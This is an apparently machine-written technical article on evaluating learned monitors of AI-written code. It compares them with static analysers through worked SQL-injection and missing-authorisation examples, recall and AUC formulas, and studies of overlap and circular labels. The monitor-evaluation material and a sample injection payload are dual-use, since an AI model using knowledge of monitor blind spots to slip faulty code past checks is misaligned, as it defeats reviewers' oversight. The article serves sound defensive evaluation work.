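# Evaluating learned safety monitors for code alongside static analysers and other deterministic checkers

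## Learned monitors and deterministic checkers in a code pipeline

Before merging a change into a shared codebase, software teams run automatic checks on it and usually have a person review it. Deterministic checkers, such as compilers, type checkers, linters and static analysers, perform most of the automatic checks. They apply fixed rules and give the same verdict on the same input. Now that language models write much of the code, some pipelines also include a learned monitor, a model trained or prompted to score code or an agent's action as unsafe or faulty. The monitor and the checkers examine the same changes and can both detect many of the same errors.

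GitHub runs such a pipeline for its own coding agent. The agent's code goes through the project's tests and linter, the static analyser CodeQL, a look-up in a database of security advisories, a scan for leaked passwords and keys, and a review by a language model (*Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools*, 2026). If any of these finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it before requesting human review. The security and review tools now run in parallel instead of one after another, which cut the waiting time by 20 per cent, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent’s validation tools are now 20% faster* (2026). GitHub also extended the analyser, the advisory look-up and the secret scan to code from Claude and OpenAI's Codex (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026).

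### One change, two versions

Suppose a coding agent has to add a page on which the customers of a web shop can look up an invoice by its number. It might write this:

```python
@login_required
def find_invoice(request):
    number = request.GET["number"]
    sql = ("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE owner = " + str(request.user.id)
           + " AND number = '" + number + "'")
    cursor.execute(sql)
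    return JsonResponse({"invoices": cursor.fetchall()})
```

The first line admits only users who have logged in. The function then takes the number from the web request, joins it into an SQL database query, and runs the query. The condition on `owner` is meant to limit each customer to their own invoices, but a user can bypass it with an attack called SQL injection. If the user types `x' OR 'a'='a`, the first quotation mark ends the quoted text early, and the rest of the input becomes part of the query. The query's last condition is then always true, so the database returns everybody's invoices.

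The agent might equally well write this:

```python
@login_required
def find_invoice(request):
    number = request.GET["number"]
    sql = "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = %s"
    cursor.execute(sql, [number])
    return JsonResponse({"invoices": cursor.fetchall()})
```

This version passes the number separately from the query, and the database treats it as plain data, so the injection no longer works. But the condition on `owner` is gone, so any customer can now read any other customer's invoice by typing its number. The program identifies the user but never checks what that user may see, a fault known as missing authorisation.

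Both faults have an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* distinguishes a weakness, an underlying condition that can lead to trouble in many products, from a vulnerability, an exploitable instance in one particular product. CWE lists weaknesses, and a related list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), records individual vulnerabilities. SQL injection in general is CWE-89, while a specific hole in one release of a billing program would get a CVE number. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks SQL injection second and missing authorisation (CWE-862) fourth, up from ninth the year before.

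Both versions pass the early checks. A parser checks only that the text is well-formed Python. A type checker checks that the types of values are compatible, so it could have reported an attempt to join text to a number if the agent had left out `str(...)` in the first version. A linter looks for discouraged habits, such as unused variables. Some linters also include security rules, and the distinction between linters and static analysers is loose.

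### How a static analyser works

A static analyser looks for errors in code without running it. The simplest technique is pattern matching, in which the tool parses the code and searches for a forbidden pattern, such as a call to `execute` with concatenated strings as its argument. This rule would miss the first version, because the function stores the joined string in `sql` before the call. It would also flag a harmless concatenation of two constants.

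Better rules therefore trace where the data comes from. According to the documentation for Semgrep, a widely used analyser, the writer of a "taint" rule specifies sources, where untrusted data enters, and sinks, the calls that such data must not reach. The writer may also specify sanitisers, which make data safe, and propagators, which pass the taint along. In the first version, `request.GET["number"]` is a source. The assignment carries the taint to `number`, string joining carries it to `sql`, and `cursor.execute` is a sink. There is no sanitiser along the way, so the tool reports a finding. The joining step requires taint tracking. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* explains that ordinary data-flow analysis follows a value only as long as it stays the same, whereas taint tracking also follows whatever the program derives from it. GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources*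 documents CodeQL's rule for this fault, which treats string formatting as bad and separate parameters as good. The rule would flag the first version and pass the second, which is correct as far as injection is concerned.

To catch the flaw in the second version, a rule would have to detect that a permission check is missing. The same code with `products` in place of `invoices` could be sound, because anyone may look at the shop's products, and nothing in the function indicates the business rule that invoices are private. Data-flow analysis is also limited because a permission check is typically an `if` statement, which carries no value and, as GitHub notes, has no node of its own in the data-flow graph. Analysers can examine the order of execution by other means, but somebody still has to specify which functions need a check and what counts as one.

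MITRE's *CWE-862* rates automated static analysis as "Limited" against missing authorisation. The tools can recognise common authorisation libraries, but they have difficulty with custom schemes and may raise false alarms on public pages. For SQL injection, MITRE's *CWE-89* rates source-code analysers "High". A team could write its own rule that every query on `invoices` must mention `owner`. That rule would catch this case, but the team would need another for each private table.

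The share of insecure code that static analysers catch depends heavily on which faults one counts. Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, had 12 models write programs for 899 tasks that come with both functional and security tests, and collected 14,495 programs that worked but were insecure. Static analysers produced a finding of the right kind on 15 per cent of these and on 12 per cent of the secure programs, so a flag barely helped to tell the two groups apart. They attribute the result largely to flaws of omission. The 15 per cent figure is not a general rate, because the study used Bandit, Semgrep, Cppcheck and Flawfinder but not CodeQL, and some of the security tests enforce limits that the task never mentions. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Generation and Training*, a review of 114 papers, cite a much more successful detector, which found 79 per cent of insecure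 code, with 96 per cent of its flags correct. But those figures hold only for the insecure patterns that its 189 rules describe, which probably explains much of the gap between 79 and 15 per cent.

Static analysis rules cover weaknesses unevenly. Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026), in *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, surveyed 246 static analysers and found that together they cover 161 CWE entries, with most tools targeting injection and memory errors. The CWE catalogue now holds 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Some of those concern hardware, so the gap for software is smaller than the difference between the two totals.

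### What "deterministic" promises

A deterministic checker gives the same verdict on the same code as long as its version and rules stay the same. A new release may give a different verdict, and a dependency that passed the advisory look-up yesterday may fail today because someone has reported a vulnerability in it.

A deterministic checker can give the same wrong verdict on every run. MITRE describes errors in both directions for SQL injection. An analyser may raise a false alarm because it fails to recognise that the code already validates its input, or miss a vulnerability because it fails to recognise that a custom function runs SQL commands. If the shop's programmers had wrapped `cursor.execute` in a function of their own, inside a library whose source the analyser lacks, the analyser could lose track of the tainted data at that call. The first version would then pass, because an analyser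 reports nothing when none of its rules match.

Tests differ somewhat from the other checkers because they run the code, so their results depend on which inputs somebody tried. A typical test would log in as customer 7, request one of that customer's invoices, and compare the answer with the expected one. Both versions pass it. A test exposes the first fault only if it sends a quotation mark, and the second only if it requests another customer's invoice. A finite set of passing tests does not establish that a program is correct, as He and colleagues point out.

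The same limit applies to run-time sanitisers, which add checks to a running program and report errors such as memory misuse. They can report only what happens on the paths the program takes, and Hermann and colleagues note that they slow the program substantially. Fuzzers cover a wider range by generating many inputs. A fuzzer might well generate the quotation mark. The second version, however, would return a valid invoice without crashing, and the fuzzer would need a separate rule about ownership to count that as a failure.

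### Three kinds of learned monitor

A trained classifier learns from many pieces of code labelled faulty or sound, then scores new code. Training sets the model's internal weights so that its scores fit the examples, without anyone writing the rules by hand. Hermann and colleagues report that such detectors often struggle outside the benchmarks on which researchers developed them, and link this partly to poor training data.

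A prompted language model needs no training of its own for the task. In the simplest arrangement of Rahman and colleagues, the model gets the code and a yes-or-no question about whether it contains a vulnerability. The score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Their main method is subtler. It presents the finished program to a model twice, once with instructions for a security review and once for a style review, and measures how readily the model would reproduce each token (a word or piece of a word) under each instruction:

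score of a token = log p(token | style review) − log p(token | security review)

A high score means the model would copy the token in a style review but would tend to write something else in a security review. A missing check can produce a high score at the line where the check should have been. In the second version of the invoice page, that line might be the query, since a model can associate the word "invoices" with private records. Whether it does so reliably needs to be measured.

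Larger systems let a model work through a whole project. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared several, including agents that follow a program from function to function and IRIS, a hybrid in which a language model infers the sources and sinks and CodeQL traces the paths between them. One tool, running on the older Claude Sonnet 3.5, cost up to $1,247.66 for a single project.

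The third kind is a linear probe, which takes a language model's activations as input. These are the list of numbers, h, that each layer produces as the model processes code. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight from a list w, sums the results and adds a learned constant b. It flags the code if this score, w·h + b, exceeds a threshold. Training finds the w and b that best separate faulty from sound examples. A probe takes very little extra computation if the model is processing the code anyway, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outside users of a commercial model generally lack.

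When a deterministic checker flags code, a person can read the rule to see why, which isn't possible with a learned monitor's score. Repeatability alone does not distinguish the two, because classifiers and probes with fixed weights also give nearly the same score each time they run on the same code.

### Counting hits and false alarms

An invented example illustrates the measures. A company's coding agents produce 20,000 changes, 1,000 of them faulty, and a static analyser examines every change.

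| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Analyser flags | 600 | 1,900 | 2,500 |
| Analyser lets through | 400 | 17,100 | 17,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 |

Recall is the share of faulty changes that the analyser flags, here 600 of 1,000, or 60 per cent. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 600 of 2,500, or 24 per cent. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound changes that the analyser flags, here 1,900 of 19,000, or 10 per cent. The base rate is the share of all changes that are faulty, here 5 per cent.

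The same checker's precision varies with the base rate of faulty changes. On a test set with equal numbers of faulty and sound changes, this analyser would have a precision of 86 per cent. In the company's real stream, three flags in four are false, and people have to read every flagged change. One audit that He and colleagues cite took about 108 person-hours for 333 samples of code. At that pace, the 2,500 flagged changes would take about 810 person-hours.

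A learned monitor usually gives a score, and users choose the threshold above which it counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-alarm rate. To compare monitors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUC (or AUROC), the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen faulty change scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The analyser in the table has only two scores, flag and no flag, and its AUC is 0.75.

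The other way to compare the methods is at a fixed false-alarm rate, which Rahman and colleagues set at 12 per cent in a test on 3,506 working programs. The static analysers flagged 18 per cent of the insecure programs, the yes-or-no question 27 per cent, and the method with two reviews 32 per cent. Combining the two-review method with the analysers flagged 37 per cent, well below the 50 per cent sum of their separate rates. Some of the shortfall may arise because the two had to share the 12 per cent false-alarm limit, and some presumably comes from programs that each would have flagged alone.

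What does a learned monitor add to a pipeline that already has checkers? At the company in the table, the analyser already catches 600 of the faults. A monitor has the other 400 left to find, among 17,100 sound changes that it could flag by mistake.

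## How overlap inflates a monitor's measured performance

A good monitor might flag both versions of the invoice page, and a test of the monitor alone would count the two flags equally. But the flag on the first version adds little, because the analyser already reports the SQL injection. The second version passes the analyser, so the monitor's flag is the only automatic warning about the missing authorisation.

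The overlap between the monitor and the deterministic checkers is the set of faults that both flag. The residual set is the code that the checkers let through, and the monitor's residual recall is the share of faults in that code that it flags. Added detections are the faults that the pipeline catches only with the monitor. If a flag from any one checker is enough to stop a change, the added detections are exactly the faults that the monitor flags in the residual set.

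### Two monitors behind one analyser

Let c be the checker's recall, r1 the monitor's recall on the faults that the checker catches, and r2 its residual recall. Out of N faults, the checker catches c·N, and the monitor flags c·r1·N of those. The checker misses the other (1 − c)·N, and the monitor flags (1 − c)·r2·N of them. A standalone test adds up all the monitor's hits and divides by N:

standalone recall = c·r1 + (1 − c)·r2

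In the pipeline, the checker catches its c·N faults whatever the monitor does with them, so the monitor can only contribute hits among the rest:

pipeline recall = c + (1 − c)·r2

The second formula does not include r1, so a vendor could double r1 and report a much higher recall without changing how well the pipeline performs.

Suppose the company with 1,000 faulty changes is choosing between two monitors that raise false alarms equally often. The analyser catches 600 of the faulty changes, so c is 0.6.

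| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flags among the 600 faults the analyser catches | 570 | 250 |
| Flags among the 400 faults it misses | 130 | 250 |
| Standalone recall | 70% | 50% |
| Residual recall | 32.5% | 62.5% |
| Pipeline recall | 73% | 85% |

Monitor A's recall is 20 points higher than monitor B's when each is tested alone. But A catches only 130 faults that the analyser misses, while B catches 250, so choosing A for its standalone recall would let 120 more faults through.

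Subtracting r2 from standalone recall leaves c·(r1 − r2), the amount by which a standalone test overstates the monitor's recall behind the checker. The test overstates A's recall by 37.5 points and understates B's by 12.5, because B does better on the faults that the analyser misses. The two measures agree only if r1 equals r2, which means that the monitor finds a fault equally often whether or not the analyser has found it. In many cases r1 is likely to be higher, because some faults are easy for any checker and some monitors learn from labels that analysers produced. The distortion also grows with c, so it matters most behind a strong analyser.

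The two separate recalls give only a range for the pipeline's recall, from the higher of the two up to their sum or 100 per cent, whichever is lower. The range is 70 to 100 per cent for A and 60 to 100 per cent for B.

### The same distortion in AUC

A monitor's AUC pools the same two groups of faults. If a monitor scores sound changes alike whether or not the analyser flags them, its AUC splits just as recall does:

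AUC = c·AUC1 + (1 − c)·AUC2

AUC1 is the chance that a monitor scores a fault the analyser catches above a sound change, and AUC2 is the same chance for a fault the analyser misses. Suppose monitor A has an AUC1 of 0.98 and an AUC2 of 0.65, while monitor B has 0.70 and 0.85. A then has the higher standalone AUC, 0.85 against 0.76, even though B is far better at ranking the faults the analyser misses.

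Real monitors probably don't score all sound changes alike. A model that gives high scores to joined SQL strings will tend to do so even for the harmless ones, which the analyser flags too. The company's 1,000 faulty and 19,000 sound changes form 19 million pairs, and the standalone AUC averages over all of them. If the monitor sees only changes that the analyser hasn't flagged, it ranks 400 faults against 17,100 sound changes, which makes 6.84 million pairs. The other 64 per cent of the pairs contain at least one change that the analyser has already flagged.

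### When two checkers have found the same error

To count overlap, an evaluator must decide for each fault whether a given warning refers to it. The evaluator can accept a warning in the same file, require one on the same line, or require one that describes the same cause.

Suppose the file with the second version of the invoice page also uses MD5, an obsolete hash function, to name cached images. The analyser warns about MD5, which is harmless there, but not about the missing authorisation forty lines further down. If any warning in the file counts as a detection, the missing authorisation is recorded as caught. A developer who reads the warning will replace MD5 or dismiss the message, and customers will still be able to open each other's invoices.

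Such a mismatch raises c and moves a real find by the monitor from the added detections into the overlap. If 100 of the company's 600 caught faults had only incidental warnings of this kind, the analyser's true recall would be 50 per cent. If A had flagged 90 of those 100 for the right reason, it would add 220 detections instead of 130. (The example otherwise assumes that all 600 warnings point at the real fault.)

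An analyser can report one problem in a piece of code and miss another. *PurpCode* (2025) describes a sample of AI-written code in which CodeQL reported a minor problem with a variable but missed an uncontrolled use of resources, which another analyser, CodeGuru, caught. Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, ran Semgrep on four WordPress plugins, each with one known vulnerability. Semgrep reported 19 issues across three of the plugins, but none was a known vulnerability. An evaluator who accepted any warning in the right plugin would have credited Semgrep with finding three of the four vulnerabilities. Neef and colleagues required the right class of flaw, entry point and parameter, so they credited it with none.

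Loose matching also inflates the scores of language models. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex Security named the right file for 80 of the 108 vulnerabilities in a benchmark from Snyk, a company that sells its own analyser, but came within two lines of the right place for only 34. The count would be 88 if only the class of flaw had to match. In one case the tool reported the first line of the function, six lines above the dangerous call. A developer would probably have found the call from there, so the figure of 34 understates detection, though it is a fair measure of how precisely the tool locates flaws.

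Matching by line works worst when the fault is missing code. The second version of the invoice page has no faulty line, so a reviewer could reasonably point to the query, the function's header or the `return`. A two-line rule would accept only some of these. Line matching suits faults with a definite sink, which are also the faults that taint rules describe.

Matching by cause avoids this problem but takes more work. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) compares the explanation in each finding with the known evidence about the flaw. It also runs the detector on the repaired version of the function, which differs only in the fix. If the finding disappears, the defect probably caused it.

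The same test works on analysers, and it takes little work because their verdicts are repeatable. The MD5 warning would remain after the invoice page was repaired, which would show that it was incidental. But the test can also reject a correct warning. If a programmer repairs an injection flaw with a custom validation function that the analyser doesn't recognise, the warning will remain even though it was correct before the repair.

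Static analysis researchers have struggled for years to match warnings to bugs. *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?* took 594 known bugs in 15 Java projects, automatically matched warnings from three analysers to them, then checked each candidate match by hand. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) cite its finding that the tools missed 95.5 per cent of the bugs, and note that other studies disagree, partly because they use different data and methods. *On the Real-World Effectiveness of Static Bug Detectors* applied two existing ways of deciding whether a tool had found a bug and introduced two more.

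### Analysers and learned predictors in 2021

*An Empirical Study of Rule-Based and Learning-Based Approaches* (Croft, Newlands and colleagues, 2021) measured the overlap directly for an earlier generation of learned monitors. The researchers ran three open-source analysers on C and C++ code. Flawfinder and RATS search for risky functions by pattern, while Cppcheck follows data flow. The learned predictors were mostly random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They used either software metrics, such as complexity, or the words and symbols in the code.

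Three of the four datasets came from open-source projects, and the fourth, Juliet, is a synthetic test suite. All results were scored by file, and a vulnerable file counted as detected if it contained any warning. The table gives the results for Cppcheck, the most precise of the analysers, and for the predictor that used code tokens.

| Dataset | Files | Vulnerable | Cppcheck: recall / precision | Token model: recall / precision | Jaccard similarity |
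|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenSSL | 2,258 | 32% | 70% / 74% | 92% / 96% | 0.86 |
| Wireshark | 3,731 | 9% | 53% / 32% | 55% / 86% | 0.43 |
| Linux kernel | 34,961 | 8% | 71% / 21% | 57% / 93% | 0.61 |
| Juliet | 200,159 | 50% | 8% / 64% | 92% / 86% | 0.53 |

The last column gives the Jaccard similarity, on a sample of each dataset, between the vulnerable files that at least one of the three analysers flagged and those that a combined predictor flagged. Jaccard similarity is the number of files on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The mean was 0.61. In the company's example, the similarity to the analyser is 570/730, or 0.78, for A and 250/850, or 0.29, for B.

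Croft and colleagues conclude that the two approaches have similar detection capabilities, based on these similarities and on recall figures that did not differ significantly. The coefficient is an awkward basis for that conclusion, because it falls both when two checkers find different faults and when one finds fewer. On Juliet, the token model found 92 per cent of the vulnerable files and Flawfinder, the best of the analysers, found 49 per cent. Even if the model had found every vulnerable file that Flawfinder found, their similarity would have been only 0.53, which is also the value reported for the combined tools.

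It also matters whether warnings are matched to flaws by file or by line. Croft and colleagues inspected vulnerable open-source files that the analysers had flagged and found that only 5 per cent had a warning on an appropriate line, compared with 77 per cent on Juliet. Most warnings in the open-source files were unrelated to the flaws. Flawfinder and RATS mainly flagged string handling and calls such as `memcpy`, whereas the real flaws were typically missing checks, for instance on the length of a buffer.

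Croft and colleagues suspect that the analysers flagged so many of the right files because vulnerable files tend to be complex and therefore contain more of the patterns that the rules flag. Consistent with this, Guo and Engler had earlier found in *Linux Kernel Developer Responses to Static Analysis Bug Reports* that analysers could direct developers to parts of the kernel with up to three times as many user-reported bugs. A warning can therefore help developers find risky code even if it doesn't describe the bug.

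The 0.61 therefore mostly measures shared files. Strict matching would remove nearly all of the analysers' detections in the open-source projects, along with the overlap. It might also remove many of the predictors' detections, but nobody can tell because the predictors label only whole files. Croft and colleagues saw the predictors flag one file and pass another that contained the same vulnerable code.

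Croft and colleagues also tried combining the two approaches. Counting a flag from either one clearly raised recall on the three open-source datasets, especially Wireshark and Linux, where the predictor had missed many vulnerable files. But precision fell so much that overall performance got worse. Feeding the number and severity of the static analysers' warnings into a predictor helped the one that used software metrics, but generally did little for the stronger token model. They conclude that the approaches "lack synergy" and recommend using one or the other.

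Croft and colleagues reached that conclusion by comparing the merged system with the predictor alone, which shows what noisy analysers add to a predictor. A company that already runs an analyser needs to know what the predictor adds to it. The study has other limits, most of which its authors state. The predictors were basic, and commercial analysers might have done better. The study split files into training and test sets at random instead of by time, so different versions of the same file could appear in both, which would favour the predictors. The open-source vulnerabilities were discovered after release, and at least some of the projects had used analysers, including Cppcheck, during development. The vulnerabilities easiest for an analyser to catch may therefore have been removed before the study began.

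### Language models against analysers

The comparisons from 2025 and 2026 use language models instead of random forests, and several report only how many faults each tool found. In *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools*, Gnieciak and Szandala (2025) tested three models and three analysers on ten small C# projects with 63 vulnerabilities. They report totals for each tool and project, but not which faults more than one tool found. *QLPro* (2025) presents a system that combines language models with static analysis, and reports totals for that system and for CodeQL.

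Li and colleagues report overlap fault by fault for 265 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java. They credited a tool with finding a vulnerability if it reported the vulnerable point in the program. The language models also reported most of the vulnerabilities that the traditional analysers found. For path traversal (tricking a program into opening files outside the intended folder), CodeQL had at most three finds of its own.

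Even without a fault-by-fault comparison, separate totals for the monitor and the analyser limit how many faults the monitor can add. If the monitor finds 48 of 50 faults and the analyser finds 28, between 26 and 28 faults are found by both, so the monitor finds 20 to 22 that the analyser misses. The table applies this reasoning to the published totals, by project or class of flaw where the studies allow it.

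| Monitor and analyser | Faults | Monitor alone | Analyser alone | Added by the monitor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Li and colleagues: Claude Code, CodeQL | 265 | 192 | 37 | 155–181 |
| The same, memory leaks only | 50 | 40 | 3 | 37–40 |
| The same leaks, with a list of the project's memory functions | 50 | 48 | 28 | 20–22 |
| Gnieciak and Szandala: GPT-4.1, CodeQL | 63 | 55 | 21 | 34–39 |
| Gnieciak and Szandala: GPT-4.1, Snyk Code | 63 | 55 | 42 | 13–19 |
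| *QLPro*: QLPro, CodeQL | 62 | 41 | 24 | 17–38 |
| Neef and colleagues: six models together, Semgrep | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The memory leaks show the effect most clearly. Many projects allocate and free memory with their own functions, which neither kind of checker reliably recognises. Li and colleagues gave the tools a list of these functions and ran them again. Claude Code's standalone recall rose from 80 to 96 per cent, but the number of leaks it found that CodeQL missed fell from at least 37 to at most 22, because CodeQL had improved even more. Measuring only the monitor's recall would have suggested that it had become more valuable to the pipeline.

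GPT-4.1, which newer models have long since overtaken, found 87 per cent of the vulnerabilities in the C# projects. It would have added at least 34 detections to CodeQL's but at most 19 to Snyk Code's, even though its own detection rate is the same in both cases.

These figures depend on the studies' matching rules. Gnieciak and Szandala required analysers to give the correct location but waived this requirement for language models, which had named the right file but the wrong lines every time. This difference may have widened the gap between the two.

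In these tests, the language models find many vulnerabilities that the static analysers miss, and overlap inflates their measured recall only slightly. Li and colleagues found that CodeQL, in its normal configuration, detected only 14 per cent of the vulnerabilities. Even if Claude Code had repeated all of CodeQL's finds, its residual recall would be 68 per cent, against a standalone recall of 72 per cent. The distortion has to be small when the static analyser finds so few of the vulnerabilities.

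Results in a real pipeline could differ. Li and colleagues used publicly known vulnerabilities in published projects, and some of those projects may have run analysers before release, as in the 2021 study. Some of the vulnerabilities may also have been in the models' training data. At a company whose analyser catches 60 per cent of new faults, c and the distortion for any given gap between r1 and r2 would both be four times as high.

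The four plugins that Neef and colleagues studied are an extreme case because Semgrep found none of the known vulnerabilities, so there was no overlap to subtract. But four vulnerabilities are far too few to estimate a rate. The models found three of them, but that count pools many runs, and no model found the fourth. Claude Opus 4.6, the best single model, found the known vulnerability in 63 per cent of its runs.

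Similar totals don't show that two sets of verdicts agree. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) had people check each of 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o for one particular weakness. The reviewers judged 61 per cent of the programs secure and Semgrep passed 60 per cent, but their verdicts matched on only 65 per cent. Unrelated verdicts with the same totals would match on about 52 per cent.

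### When a repeated detection still has value

Flagging a fault that the analyser has already flagged does not raise pipeline recall, but the second flag can be useful as corroboration. If monitor A also flags 5 per cent of the company's 1,900 false analyser warnings, it agrees with the analyser on 665 changes, of which 570 contain faults and 95 are false alarms. Reviewers who started with these changes would find a fault in 86 per cent of them, compared with 24 per cent of all the changes the analyser flagged.

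Firouzi and Ghafari measured a similar effect between two analysers. When CodeQL and Semgrep agreed that a program was vulnerable, they were right 76 per cent of the time, against 67 per cent for CodeQL alone and 52 per cent for Semgrep alone. But only 30 per cent of the vulnerable programs were flagged by both. Their separate recalls were 34 and 54 per cent, so accepting a flag from either would have caught 58 per cent. Agreement is therefore a good way to decide what to read first, but a reviewer who read only the programs flagged by both would miss most of the vulnerable ones.

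The second flag also has to be reasonably independent of the first. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) points out that many combined systems include the analyser's results in the language model's input as evidence. If the model then flags the same code, it may only be following the analyser's warning.

When the monitor is used to corroborate the analyser's warnings, the relevant numbers are r1 and the monitor's false-alarm rate on the changes that the analyser flags. Monitor A is clearly better for this, with an r1 of 95 per cent against B's 42. Standalone recall is the right measure only if the team drops every analyser warning that the monitor doesn't confirm and still acts on the monitor's own flags, because a change is then stopped exactly when the monitor flags it.

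A more serious objection is that an ignored warning does not stop a fault. False positives are a main reason why developers ignore or abandon analysers, as *Trusting the Tool* notes, and a fault that everyone scrolls past ends up in the product. Let a be the share of correctly flagged faults that somebody fixes because of the analyser's warning. If the team acts on all of the monitor's flags, and the warnings it ignores are a random selection, the share of faults it stops is

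c·[a + (1 − a)·r1] + (1 − c)·r2

This equals pipeline recall when a is 1 and standalone recall when a is 0. For the company, it is 0.70 + 0.03a for A and 0.50 + 0.35a for B. A is therefore the better choice if the team fixes fewer than 62.5 per cent of the faults that the analyser correctly reports, and many teams could well fix fewer than that.

Both assumptions favour the monitor. Guo and Engler found that kernel developers fixed the easy bugs first and put off difficult ones, which could be critical, so the ignored warnings are unlikely to be a random selection. People can learn to ignore a monitor too. On current open-source projects, Li and colleagues estimate that 74 per cent of Claude Code's warnings were false in C and C++ and 82 per cent in Java, compared with 86 and 77 per cent for CodeQL. The estimates for Codex were much lower, at 9 and 32 per cent, but it produced fewer warnings.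 A manual check of 621 labels found 94 per cent of them correct, but Codex did the labelling, including for its own warnings.

A simpler remedy for suppressed warnings is to leave a rule's catches out of c if the team has switched off the rule or its findings don't block a merge. The affected faults then move into the residual set, and the ordinary formula applies. Standalone recall is the right measure only if nobody acts on any of the analyser's warnings. In that case, making the warnings binding may be cheaper than buying a monitor that repeats them.

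The last objection concerns explanations. An analyser might report "query built from user-controlled sources" and give a line number, while a language model could show what a customer would have to type to read other people's invoices. *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) presents SAFE, a tool that uses a language model to explain a static analyser's findings. The researchers evaluated GPT-4o's explanations in a study with security trainers, and expect the approach to help mainly developers with beginner to intermediate experience in security.

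This is a real benefit, but recall doesn't measure it. SAFE starts from the analyser's finding, so the model could write a useful explanation even if it couldn't detect any faults by itself. A better explanation raises a, and a team can measure that by comparing how many reported faults developers fix correctly with and without it. Standalone recall matters here if the monitor explains only what it has flagged itself and developers can't act on a warning without the explanation. It also matters if the team removes the analyser because it prefers the monitor's reports. Then c is zero, every fault is in the residual set, and the two formulas give the same number.

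## Who decides that the code is faulty

The comparison of monitors A and B assumed that someone knows which 1,000 of the company's 20,000 changes are faulty. An evaluator needs a reference label for every change, which is a verdict on whether the change is faulty that the evaluation treats as true. Evaluators may be tempted to take these labels from the analyser, because it can label any amount of code without human work.

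### Grading a monitor against the analyser

Suppose the company labels a change faulty only if the analyser has caught a fault in it. For simplicity, assume someone has already discarded the analyser's 1,900 false warnings. Then 600 changes are labelled faulty and 19,400 are labelled sound, but 400 of those labelled sound have faults that the analyser missed. Suppose also that each monitor flags 950 of the 19,000 changes that really are sound.

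| | A, true labels | A, analyser's labels | B, true labels | B, analyser's labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Recall | 70% | 95% | 50% | 42% |
| Precision | 42% | 35% | 34% | 17% |
| False-alarm rate | 5.0% | 5.6% | 5.0% | 6.2% |

A's recall rises to 95 per cent because the 270 faults that both A and the analyser missed are no longer counted. The 130 faults that A finds and the analyser misses now count as false alarms, as do B's 250. B gets the higher false-alarm rate because it would add almost twice as many detections to the pipeline as A.

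This is label circularity: when a checker supplies the labels, the evaluation measures how well the monitor imitates the checker. Measured recall is then exactly r1, the monitor's recall on faults that the analyser catches, which has no effect on pipeline recall. The residual recall r2 moves into the false alarms. If S is the number of sound changes and f the monitor's true false-alarm rate, then

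measured false-alarm rate = [f·S + (1 − c)·r2·N] / [S + (1 − c)·N]

For a given f, this rate always rises with r2. A copy of the analyser would get a perfect score but add nothing, while a monitor that flagged only the 400 faults the analyser missed would score zero on both recall and precision, even though it and the analyser would together catch every fault.

Leaving the false warnings in makes the evaluation worse. The company would then have 2,500 changes labelled faulty, and a monitor would score higher for repeating any of the analyser's 1,900 mistakes. A monitor that matched those labels perfectly would have a true precision of 24 per cent.

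### Datasets that analysers labelled

Researchers have trained and tested detectors on such labels for years. In *Automated Vulnerability Detection in Source Code Using Deep Representation Learning* (2018), Russell, Kim and colleagues wanted to train neural networks on far more real C and C++ functions than people could label. They considered labelling the functions by running the code, but roughly 400 functions from one module of an image library took nearly a day. Labels derived from commit messages were poor. So they ran three static analysers (Clang's, Cppcheck and Flawfinder) on functions from Debian and GitHub. Security researchers reviewed the 390 types of finding and kept 149 that could plausibly lead to a vulnerability. About 6.8 per cent of the nearly 1.3 million functions left after removing duplicates had such a finding and were labelled "vulnerable". The labelled functions make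 up the Draper VDISC dataset.

Russell and colleagues' best model predicted the reports of three analysers on this code with an AUC of 0.904. A much cruder model, which counted the tokens in a function and ignored their order, reached 0.883. They say it relied on signs of length and complexity and on frequently misused calls such as `memcpy`. Flawfinder flags the same calls, so counting tokens is probably enough to reproduce many of its reports.

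On the open-source functions, the three analysers together would have scored 100 per cent by construction, because the labels came from them. Russell and colleagues therefore compared their models with the analysers on Juliet, a synthetic test suite whose labels don't come from analysers. The networks did far better there than any of the analysers, though they had trained on other parts of the same suite. Russell and colleagues recommended that future work take its labels from running the code or from security patches, so that the models would complement static analysis better. Others kept using the dataset, VDISC, as it was. *Code2Image* (2021) evaluated a detector on its labels three years later.

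To build IBM's D2A dataset, Zheng, Pujar and colleagues (2021) checked the warnings of the analyser Infer instead of accepting them as correct. They ran Infer on six open-source projects, before and after each commit that looked like a bug fix. They labelled a warning a probable bug if it disappeared with the fix and a probable false alarm if it never disappeared. From 349 million reports they obtained 18,653 probable bugs and about 1.28 million probable false alarms. One source of error was that Infer does not always report the same findings on the same code, especially when it runs in parallel, so a warning could disappear without any repair. They ran Infer in a single thread to limit this.

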